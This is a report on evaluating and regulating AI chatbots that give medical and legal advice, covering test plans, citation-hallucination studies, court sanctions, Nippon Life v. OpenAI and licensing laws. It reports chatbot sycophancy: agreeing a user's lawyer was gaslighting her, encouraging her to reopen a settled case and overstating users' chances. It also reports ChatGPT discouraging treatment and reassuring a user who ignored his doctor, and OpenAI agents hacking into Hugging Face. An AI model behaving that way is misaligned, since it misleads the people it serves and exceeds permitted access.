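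### A test plan for a deployer

A deployer can start its test set with its own users' messages, after removing names and other identifying details. It should add emergencies, including some that begin with a vague message or become clear only as symptoms worsen, and questions about stopping medicines, since these may look routine. Three doctors should agree on the acceptable levels of care and the essential advice for each case before they see any answers. If they can't agree on a case, the product's answer to it shouldn't count as a clear failure.

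The number of different emergencies in a test matters more than the number of answers. If a product handles all of n unrelated emergencies correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that a product misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a deployer needs to test it on about 300 without a miss. Sixteen versions of the same asthma attack count as little more than one emergency. If three doctors each spend five minutes on every case, preparing 300 cases takes 75 hours of their time, which most companies that offer medical advice can afford.

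The test should use the finished product with all its instructions and safeguards, and allow free-form answers and follow-up questions. Scripted replies work better than a simulated patient because they give every version of the product the same facts. Each case should run several times. Some runs should add a reassuring relative, a wrong diagnosis, an irrelevant normal test result or a plan to keep something from the doctor.

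Graders should record missed emergencies, unnecessary hospital visits, dangerous recommendations and omissions separately, because a single average could hide a missed stroke among good answers about colds. An AI grader can check for particular items if doctors review a sample of its decisions, including every answer that appears to miss an emergency. The deployer should decide before seeing the results how many unnecessary hospital visits it would accept to catch one more emergency, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whatever number lets the product pass.

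The next step is a trial with members of the public, which is probably the step companies are most inclined to skip. Half the participants use the product, half use whatever they normally would, and both groups say what they would do. About 43% of participants in the study by Bean and colleagues chose the right level of care. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53%. Paying each participant £2.25, as Bean and colleagues did, would cost about £1,800, plus staff time and recruitment fees, which is trivial for a company with millions of users.

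If the product passes, the deployer can release it to a small share of users and have clinicians review the flagged conversations plus a random sample of the rest, since an emergency the product missed won't be flagged. The deployer should repeat the written tests whenever the model or its instructions change, and keep some test cases private. Wu and colleagues deliberately trained a model on their public cases, and it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the hidden ones. A company could unintentionally get the same result if it keeps adjusting its product until it passes the same 300 cases.

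## Testing how reliable legal answers are

A wrong legal answer is often easier to catch than a wrong medical one because it tends to cite a case or statute that anyone can look up. But many people don't check, and some of the most damaging mistakes come without a citation.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five types: the case does not exist, the case name and reference number belong to different cases, the page number is wrong, the quoted words are not in the decision, and the decision is real and correctly quoted but does not support the point. An answer with correct citations can still apply the wrong state's law, rely on a repealed statute, give the wrong deadline or encourage a hopeless claim.

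### One answer, line by line

Suppose a business sues a man in Philadelphia in federal court over an online review. He receives the papers on Friday, December 11, 2026, and asks a chatbot what to do. The answer in the table is invented, but its three citations come from errors in real filings that Liu and colleagues describe.

| What the chatbot writes | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days to respond." | Find the rules of the court named on the papers and count the days | Wrong: federal courts normally allow 21 days, while California's state courts allow 30 |
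| "The complaint must quote your exact words, as *Blackwell v. Eskin* held." | Read the decision | The case is real but doesn't discuss this |
| "*Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) agrees." | Search a case-law database | No such case |
| "Judges possess an 'inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct' (*Chambers v. NASCO*)." | Search the decision for the quoted words | The words aren't there, although courts do have such a power |
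| "Countersue for harassment. You have a strong claim." | Look for Pennsylvania cases in which such a claim succeeded | Pennsylvania courts don't recognise harassment as a separate civil claim |

The line about 30 days could do the most harm. Twenty-one days from December 11 is New Year's Day, a holiday, so he has until Monday, January 4. If he follows the chatbot, he will respond on January 11, and by then the business may have started seeking a default judgment. Software that checks citations wouldn't catch this error because the line doesn't cite anything.

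A false citation also doesn't prove that the statement of law is false. The complaint may well have to identify the words at issue, but under a different authority from the one cited. Graders should therefore record separately whether the law is right and whether the source supports it. They should also check for omissions. Here, the AI didn't ask when the papers arrived, or mention that truth is a defence to defamation or that the man's home insurance might pay for a lawyer.

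### How often models invent cases

Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had powered the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference. The share of false citations was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Models released since then may do better, but this trend is no reason to assume they will.

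Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. If errors are independent, a document with 15 citations has a 17% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 64% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document and less famous ones, so readers have more to check and are less likely to recognise a fake.

AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from old appeal briefs and asked several models with search tools to find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Half of the extracts contained a planted error. Errors are rarer in a careful lawyer's brief, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

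False alarms occur partly because free case-law databases are incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, the main free US collection, did not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about two-thirds. Page numbers are another problem, because for many cases only paid databases have them. People without a lawyer usually can't afford those databases, so a deployer that can afford them should check citations for them.

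### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI invented. On October 12, 2026, his page listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded the list. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases, and lawyers for 587.

Earlier counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

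| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | – |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list grew faster in early 2026 than in late 2025, but its growth then held steady at about five cases a day. These rates are only a rough guide to when the errors happened, because Charlotin can add a decision long after a court issued it.

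The list can't show how often AI gets the law wrong. Charlotin includes a case when a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, and he makes a few exceptions where AI use was only alleged. Let F be the number of AI-assisted filings, h the share that contain invented material, and d the share of those that a court notices and discusses in a decision. The number of cases on the list is roughly

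N = F × h × d

and only N is known. If Americans have made a million AI-assisted filings and courts discussed a tenth of the bad ones, 1,492 cases would mean that 1.5% of filings contained invented material. If courts discussed one in a hundred, it would be 15%. The growth of the list could likewise come from more AI use, worse output or more suspicious judges. Nor does the split show that self-represented people are more careless than lawyers, since nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI.

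Many harmful errors would never reach the list. If the man in Philadelphia loses by default because a chatbot gave him the wrong deadline, the court has no filing from him to examine and probably never hears about the chatbot.

### How courts respond

Many of the decisions contain only a warning. By Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Among those that give a dollar figure above $1, the median amount is $3,000. Some penalties are much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led the judge to end the case. The judge then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

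Candour after the discovery seems to matter a good deal. In a Minnesota case on Charlotin's list, a self-represented man admitted relying on an AI drafting tool and apologised, and the judge decided not to pursue sanctions. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

Some lawyers make things worse by correcting only the visible part of an error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supported. The judge called this a coverup, and the penalties and costs reached $110,204, the largest figure on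 the list for a US case involving a lawyer. A legal chatbot can easily make the same mistake. When it finds that one of its citations is false, it should also withdraw the claim that the citation supported, unless it finds a real source for that claim.

Asking the AI to check its own work isn't enough either. A self-represented man in Indiana got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which, according to Charlotin, contained more invented material.

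### Tools that look up the law

A model that answers from documents it has just retrieved should make up less. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hallucination-Free?*, using legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Some makers had promised that their tools would not invent citations. The tools did better than GPT-4 alone, but 17% to 33% of their answers still contained false or unsupported statements.

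Those figures are now old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study didn't cover the companies' newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel, both released in 2025. But in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports more favourable results, based on answers collected in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 US research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78% overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the legal products on accuracy, at 80%, but its sources were weaker. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

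This is good evidence that AI can compete with lawyers on well-posed research questions, but the comparison somewhat favors the AI products. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to take part. The lawyers lost marks for shorter answers that left out elements of the model answer, but fewer of their answers scored zero.

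Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on the EU's data protection law and a national civil code, checking each claim in an answer separately. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the law. The lowest figure came from a system using GPT-5 on the civil code. A measure meant to count only contradicted claims gives 16.6% for the same answers. It couldn't exceed 8.3% if both measures used the same claims and reference text, so 8.3% shouldn't be taken as the system's error rate.

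AI systems did badly when a question assumed something false, such as a right that the law doesn't grant, because they had to reject the assumption before answering. Questions written for ordinary citizens generally produced more errors than those written for legal experts.

Tests tend to lag behind the products. The strongest model in the Das study, for example, was GPT-5, from August 2025. Thomson Reuters has had lawyers review its current CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*), but a vendor's own test can't replace an independent one.

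### Questions from people without lawyers

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks give models questions in which lawyers have already picked out the relevant facts, put them in order and removed the rest, which is a large part of a lawyer's job. To show why this matters, they added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 law exam questions. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. Those models were already old when they were tested, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on the experiment.

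In a small experiment in China, reported in *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read about a real civil case for two minutes and then wrote from memory to a legal assistant, asking whether the claim would succeed. The law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the others included 68.1%, though their messages were about as long. People presumably remember their own disputes better than a stranger's, but they still may not know which details matter. People in Bean's medical trial similarly left out symptoms.

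Neither study tested whether people handle a legal problem better with a chatbot than without one. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems and found that favourable outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1. Such posts can't settle the question, because people report their own results, and someone who lost a good claim through bad advice may never learn that the advice was bad.

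### AI writing in federal complaints

Two 2026 studies looked for AI writing in complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check 200 federal civil complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose every year after that, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

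The sample behind the 18% included complaints written by lawyers, so the figure is not a share of self-represented complaints, as people sometimes quote it. It also represents only 36 documents, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 13% to 24%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI detectors are unreliable, that the benchmark cited for Pangram didn't cover legal text, and that such tools flag non-native English speakers too often. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which answers much of this. But the archive underrepresents self-represented people, so the detector's false positive rate for their writing is less certain.

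Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints in civil rights and certain other statutory cases. His measure combines three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI uses unusually often, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of older complaints that the measure flagged. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share left after this subtraction was 13.9%. A looser threshold gives 15.4% and a stricter one 10.3%. The measure can't show whether any particular person used AI, and it would miss someone who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint alone.

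### Whether AI helps people in court

For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding cases brought by prisoners. Their share was 16.8% in fiscal 2025, according to Shah and Levy. AI is a plausible cause, because the increase is largest in types of cases where a plaintiff mainly has to tell a clear story, and there is almost no increase in patent cases. But Georgetown Law points to rising household debt and reduced federal enforcement, which could also lead more people to go to court without a lawyer. Neither study can separate these causes.

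More lawsuits could be good or bad. Lou and Shin cite an estimate that about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts have at least one party without a lawyer. For many people, then, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before he and his son used AI to sue four universities for discrimination. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that he has won several procedural points, including partly defeating a motion to dismiss. Liu and colleagues cite a North Carolina bankruptcy court that recognised that people representing themselves stand to gain the most from AI.

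Complaints flagged for signs of AI writing look more professional. In Cohen-Sasson's data, those not written on standard forms have a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.0 before ChatGPT. Among complaints whose cases had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the unflagged ones from the same period. Flagged plaintiffs also won less often when a case reached a clear judgment. However, there were only 47 such cases and about three wins, far too few to show a difference.

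The higher dismissal rate doesn't prove that AI harmed these people's cases. If AI mostly adds weak claims that nobody would otherwise have filed, the average result can fall even while some people with good claims do better. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the effort of drafting a complaint used to discourage weak claims, and that a lawyer might have advised the person not to file. A chatbot removes that effort and tends to agree with its user. The insurer Nippon Life alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a dispute she had settled.

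The best sign of a benefit is the rise in settlements. Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by mid-2025. Dismissals by a judge rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Some of the settlements probably gave people money they were owed, but a defendant may also pay a small sum to end a weak case because fighting it would cost more.

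Some of the burden falls on courts and opponents. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were adding 158% more entries to each court's records in their first 180 days than the earlier average. A plaintiff who loses is also out the $405 filing fee, unless the court waived it, and may have spent months on a claim that a lawyer would have quickly rejected.

### A test plan for a legal product

A deployer should test its product on messages from people without legal training, including ones that omit the state, the date legal papers arrived or an earlier settlement. For each case, lawyers should agree beforehand which missing facts the product needs to ask for. The test should also include questions that assume a right that doesn't exist, and questions with deadlines that fall on weekends or holidays, because software can check a date exactly.

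Whether a product gives users too much encouragement is harder to grade, but a deployer can measure it by describing the same dispute from each side. The user is the tenant in one conversation and the landlord in another, and both ask for their chance of winning. If only one of them can win, the two answers should add up to about 100%. If the product gives the tenant 70% and the landlord 65%, it is overstating at least one side's chances. The deployer can also check the accuracy of the estimates by using cases that courts decided after the model was trained.

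Finally, the deployer should compare people who use the product with people who don't, as in Bean's trial. Lawyers who don't know which group each person was in can judge whether the person found the right deadline, recognised a hopeless claim and chose a sensible next step. Some participants should get disputes where the best step is not to sue.

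## Licensing law and liability for AI advice

Even a product that passes these tests may break the law. Every US state reserves the practice of medicine and law for people with a licence, mainly because patients and clients can't easily judge an adviser before bad advice harms them. The state therefore checks advisers' training before licensing them and can later revoke the licence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) describes the aims as maintaining professional standards and protecting the public from abuse and fraud.

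A licence also brings duties that a chatbot doesn't have. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets, for example, and courts generally can't force either of them to reveal what they discussed. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes a February 2026 ruling by a federal judge in New York that this protection didn't cover documents a criminal defendant had made with the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. On the same day, a judge in Michigan protected material that a woman representing herself had prepared with ChatGPT. People who tell a chatbot about a legal dispute therefore can't be sure that the conversation will stay private.

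Licensing has protected lawyers as well as clients. Kalish (2026) writes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that many states let almost anyone practise law until the mid-1800s. Later in the century, corporations began competing with lawyers for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers.

### What counts as unauthorised practice

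Unauthorised practice means doing, without a licence, work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Definitions of this work are broad. In Illinois, practising law includes preparing court papers and, according to the state's supreme court, "all advice to clients" in legal matters.

A book on tenancy law doesn't break this rule, because every reader gets the same text. The rule is harder to apply when the answer depends on the reader's circumstances. Forrest and Caravello, in *Containment and Counsel*, a law firm's podcast, discuss a tenant who wants her deposit back. A chatbot might explain the state's rules on deposits, say that those rules could entitle her to a refund, tell her that on her facts she has a good chance, and offer to write the claim. The first answer is general information and the last is close to what a lawyer does, but nobody has settled where between them the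 practice of law begins.

The statutes may also not apply to software or its developer, because, as Forrest and Caravello point out, they describe what a person does. But US courts have held the owners of software responsible before. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned the sale there of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts. The state legislature soon legalised such programs, as long as they carry a clear statement that they are no substitute for a lawyer. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court found that the owner of a bankruptcy website had practised law, partly because the site selected the exemptions each customer should claim.

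In both cases, programmers had written the rules that produced the advice. Nobody at OpenAI writes or approves the sentences ChatGPT gives a particular user, so the older rulings don't settle the question.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A federal case in Chicago may help to answer it. It began with a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre, who had carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Her employer's insurer, an American subsidiary of Nippon Life, paid her benefits from 2019 until November 2021, when it decided that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, then settled in January 2024, receiving a payment and giving up all claims connected with the policy. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which normally prevents the same claim from being brought again.

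Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) alleges in its complaint that she came to regret the settlement. On January 7, 2025, her lawyer told her that the case couldn't be reopened. She uploaded his message to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

As the complaint describes it, the motion was partly right about the law. Federal Rule 60(b) lets a court reopen a case, and she apparently filed two days before the one-year limit for her grounds expired. One of those grounds is misconduct by the opposing party, but the motion accused her own former lawyer of pressuring her to sign a blank signature page. The other is new evidence, but the motion relied on settlement terms that she said she hadn't known about when she signed. The judge refused to reopen the lawsuit,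 writing that second thoughts were not a valid reason to do so.

She kept filing, and Nippon attributes another 30 documents in that case to ChatGPT. It lists 57 more in a second lawsuit, which she had brought against other companies and extended to Nippon in March 2025. The complaint's lists add up to 87 filings, but National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports at least 44 and Kalish's article reports more than 60. One filing cited a decision that doesn't exist. Another demanded proof that Nippon's lawyer, who had asked for more time after an accident, was unwell.

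Nippon sued OpenAI, but not Dela Torre, in March 2026. It seeks $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. Nippon claims that OpenAI knew of the settlement and induced Dela Torre to break it, and that OpenAI helped her misuse the courts to harass the insurer. Its third claim is unauthorised practice under the Illinois Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s and forbids any "person" to practise law without a licence.

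Kalish thinks the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 is the obvious statute to use against a company, but Nippon did not invoke it. That may prove a mistake, because the 1917 act would have put the focus on whether a corporation was providing legal services, while the Attorney Act gives OpenAI more room to argue about whether ChatGPT is a person.

OpenAI made that argument in May 2026, when it asked the court to dismiss the case. In its filing, quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company contends that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also says that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that dealing with her arguments was the judge's job. It adds that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT in place of professional advice.

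Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and monitored its conversations. It also cites OpenAI's account of a 2026 incident in which its AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon argues contradicts the idea that such a system merely predicts words.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as an aid to justice while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because a book of court forms also helps people without being tailored to their cases. The comparison is limited, though, because a book couldn't have responded to her lawyer's letter and told her not to trust him.

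Timing is a bigger problem for Nippon's first claim. By Nippon's own account, Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, four days before she turned to ChatGPT. The chatbot may have strengthened that wish and made it much easier to act on, but a court could well decide that it didn't induce her to break the agreement. It is also doubtful that OpenAI "knew" of a contract just because a user mentioned it in a conversation that perhaps no employee ever read.

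*Designed to Cross* suggests treating ChatGPT as a defective product instead. On this view, OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to refuse "tailored legal conclusions", and a warning in the terms of service doesn't make up for the missing safeguard. This approach avoids the question of whether software can practise law, but it fits Nippon poorly because product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property. Illinois courts generally don't allow it for purely financial losses such as legal fees. A ban on tailored conclusions would also have stopped ChatGPT from telling Dela Torre, correctly, that her case was almost certainly over.

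The court doesn't seem to have ruled on any of this. In the summer, Forrest and Caravello reported that the motion to dismiss was on hold while the court considered reassigning the case. In October, Kalish wrote that the case was still pending.

### The medical lawsuits

The plaintiffs who sued over medical advice suffered physical or psychological harm, so they avoid the problem of purely financial loss. They still have to show that the advice caused the harm.

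Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says its chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

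David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, is suing under California law. He says that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, CBS News reported in October. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT.

Bowen Wan's parents make a similar licensing argument about the schedule she used to stop her epilepsy medicine. The cause of her death may be hard to prove. According to Harrison Dupré, the medicine became less effective around 2021, and Wan began having seizures almost daily. OpenAI could argue that she might have had a fatal seizure anyway. Her parents could reply that frequent seizures made it even more dangerous to stop the medicine so quickly.

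In California, breaking a safety law can help prove negligence, which is one reason to accuse a chatbot's owner of unauthorised practice. Another state law, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Companies can still argue that they took reasonable care, or that something else caused the injury. No court seems to have ruled yet in any of the three suits on whether ChatGPT practised medicine.

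The Texas attorney general has instead used consumer protection law, suing OpenAI and Altman on October 23, 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. This approach may be more promising because Texas doesn't have to show that a chatbot can practise a profession.

### Laws against false credentials

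State legislatures can write rules for AI without waiting for the courts. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a health care licence, both in advertising and in what the chatbot tells users. Naming a chatbot "Dr Maya, MD" would clearly risk breaking this law. The state's licensing boards can act against the developer or the deployer, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. But the law doesn't cover lawyers' titles, and it doesn't limit the advice itself.

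The New York State Senate considered a much broader rule in *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025), which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced that April. The original text would have stopped companies from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unauthorised practice if it came from a person. It applied to law, medicine and a dozen other fields, including engineering. Users could have sued for their losses, and telling them they were talking to a machine would have been no defence. The law firm Dechert warned that the bill could expose some companies to more liability than comparable laws in other states do.

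The Senate narrowed the bill in May 2026, so many descriptions of it are out of date. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), only forbids deployers from knowingly letting their chatbots impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Users could no longer sue under it, although its heading still refers to "liability for damages".

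In August, Gonzalez introduced a successor, S10675. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is nearly identical to the first bill but adds teachers. Neither version would make a deployer liable just for giving substantive advice. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the first bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5. The second went to the same committee. Both will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes them.

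The bills exempt developers that license their technology to someone else, so a small firm that rents a model would carry the responsibility alone. A deployer would have a defence if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. It would also have to tell users that they are talking to AI, in text at least as large as the largest text on its website, a requirement that does not suit a voice service.

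The word "knowingly" could cause more trouble. The bills treat every deployer as knowing that a chatbot can't hold a licence, but leave unclear whether a company "knowingly permits" a false claim it never looked for. If not, a deployer that monitors its chatbot would run a greater legal risk than one that doesn't.

### Should deployers be liable for the advice itself?

In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026), the senator compares a chatbot with a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone ill. That person would be criminally liable, and she sees no reason to exempt a company whose chatbot does the same. She says there are documented cases of chatbots giving users false medical licence numbers. A New York State Bar Association committee also backed her bill in its March 2026 *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545*, though lawyers have an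 interest in limiting competition.

There is also a good argument for liability even when a chatbot makes no false claim. The company earns money from the answers and can correct a dangerous pattern once for millions of users, while each user sees only their own conversations. If users bear all the losses, the company has too little reason to look for such patterns.

The main objection is that broad liability would also suppress useful answers. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argued that the original bill left courts to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorised practice begins. Gonzalez said that chatbots could still give general information and advice if they didn't present it as coming from a licensed professional, but the original bill didn't clearly limit liability in that way. A cautious company would probably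 have refused far more questions than the law required.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions from tenants. The answers save 50,000 of them $1,000 each and cost another 1,000 of them $10,000 each, so tenants gain $50 million and lose $10 million. If the company earns ten cents per answer, it makes $100,000. A rule that made it pay for every loss would lead it to refuse all the questions, leaving tenants $40 million worse off than without the rule.

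Now suppose a reminder to check court deadlines would cost $20,000 to build and prevent half of the losses. If the company had to pay only for losses it could have prevented with reasonable care, which is roughly how negligence law works, it would build the reminder and keep answering. A ban on false credentials, combined with liability for careless design, therefore seems better than a ban on substantive advice. However, an injured person has to work out which precaution the company neglected, which can require expensive experts and access to the company's records. Negligence law also often gives little help to people who lose only money, as most victims of bad legal advice do.

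### Therapy and medical devices

Several states have stricter rules for mental health. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they can't leave treatment decisions or therapeutic conversations to it. Nevada also bans AI products that offer professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts the sale of users' data.

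The stricter laws work best against products sold as therapy. A general chatbot may give something very like therapy to a user who says she feels hopeless, even though the company behind it never offered therapy.

US medical device law has a similar gap because it depends on a product's intended use, which regulators judge largely from the maker's claims. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device, and the riskier kinds need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can check the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. A company that advertises an app for diagnosing skin cancer is therefore subject to the FDA's rules, while a general chatbot that gives the same opinion may not be. This gives companies a reason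 to describe their products vaguely, even if users rely on them for the same advice.

### Germany

In 2021 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on a simpler kind of legal software. Smartlaw asked users questions and assembled a contract from prewritten clauses, and the Hamburg bar association wanted it banned. German law defines a legal service as work on another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. The court allowed Smartlaw because it worked much like a book of forms, and users didn't expect an examination of their particular case. ChatGPT's alleged advice to Dela Torre would be harder to defend on this reasoning because it concerned a letter about her own lawsuit.

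Germany and other EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly includes software, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss.

It is less certain whether EU product liability law covers bad advice. In 2021 the EU's top court held that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like that newspaper column or a faulty machine.

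### What a deployer can do in the United States

The table gives the general position in December 2026. It includes California's separate rule for clinics that use AI to write to patients about their health.

| Service | What it may say | What the deployer must disclose | What could lead to a lawsuit or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medical or legal information | How a medicine or a law works | In some states, that the user is talking to AI; New York's bills would add a notice | Injury from careless design; misleading claims about safety |
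| Individual advice | Unsettled, and riskier as the answer becomes more specific to the user | The same | The same, and unauthorised practice if courts accept that claim |
| Chatbot with a professional name or title | Nothing that implies a health care licence in California | Under New York's bills, no notice would excuse impersonation | Action by California's licensing boards or, if a bill passes, New York's attorney general |
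| Mental health support | Self-help information, but no AI therapy in Illinois or Nevada | In Utah, that the chatbot is AI | Fines in Illinois and Nevada; injury claims |
| Messages from a California clinic | Information about the patient's health | That AI wrote the message and how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional reviewed it | Action by the clinic's regulator or the doctor's licensing board |
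| Software sold to diagnose or treat disease | Claims that fit the use the FDA permits | The instructions and warnings the FDA requires | FDA enforcement; injury claims |

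## Deciding which medical and legal questions to answer

The law doesn't settle how far a general chatbot may go in advising an individual, so each deployer has to decide. It can start by sorting requests into four levels.

At the lowest level, the chatbot gives general information, such as how a medicine works or what a law says. At the second, it explains a document or decision the user already has, such as a letter about a diagnosis. At the third, it gives individual advice, such as whether the user should stop taking a medicine. At the highest, it acts for the user, for example by issuing a prescription or filing a claim in court.

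Risk tends to rise as answers move from general information to individual advice, because the user does less of the thinking. But a false general statement about the signs of a stroke could kill someone, while bad individual advice about an acne cream may cause only a rash.

### Eight requests

The table places four medical and four legal requests on the scale. Lisinopril is a common blood pressure medicine.

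| Request | Level |
|---|---|
| "How does lisinopril lower blood pressure?" | General information |
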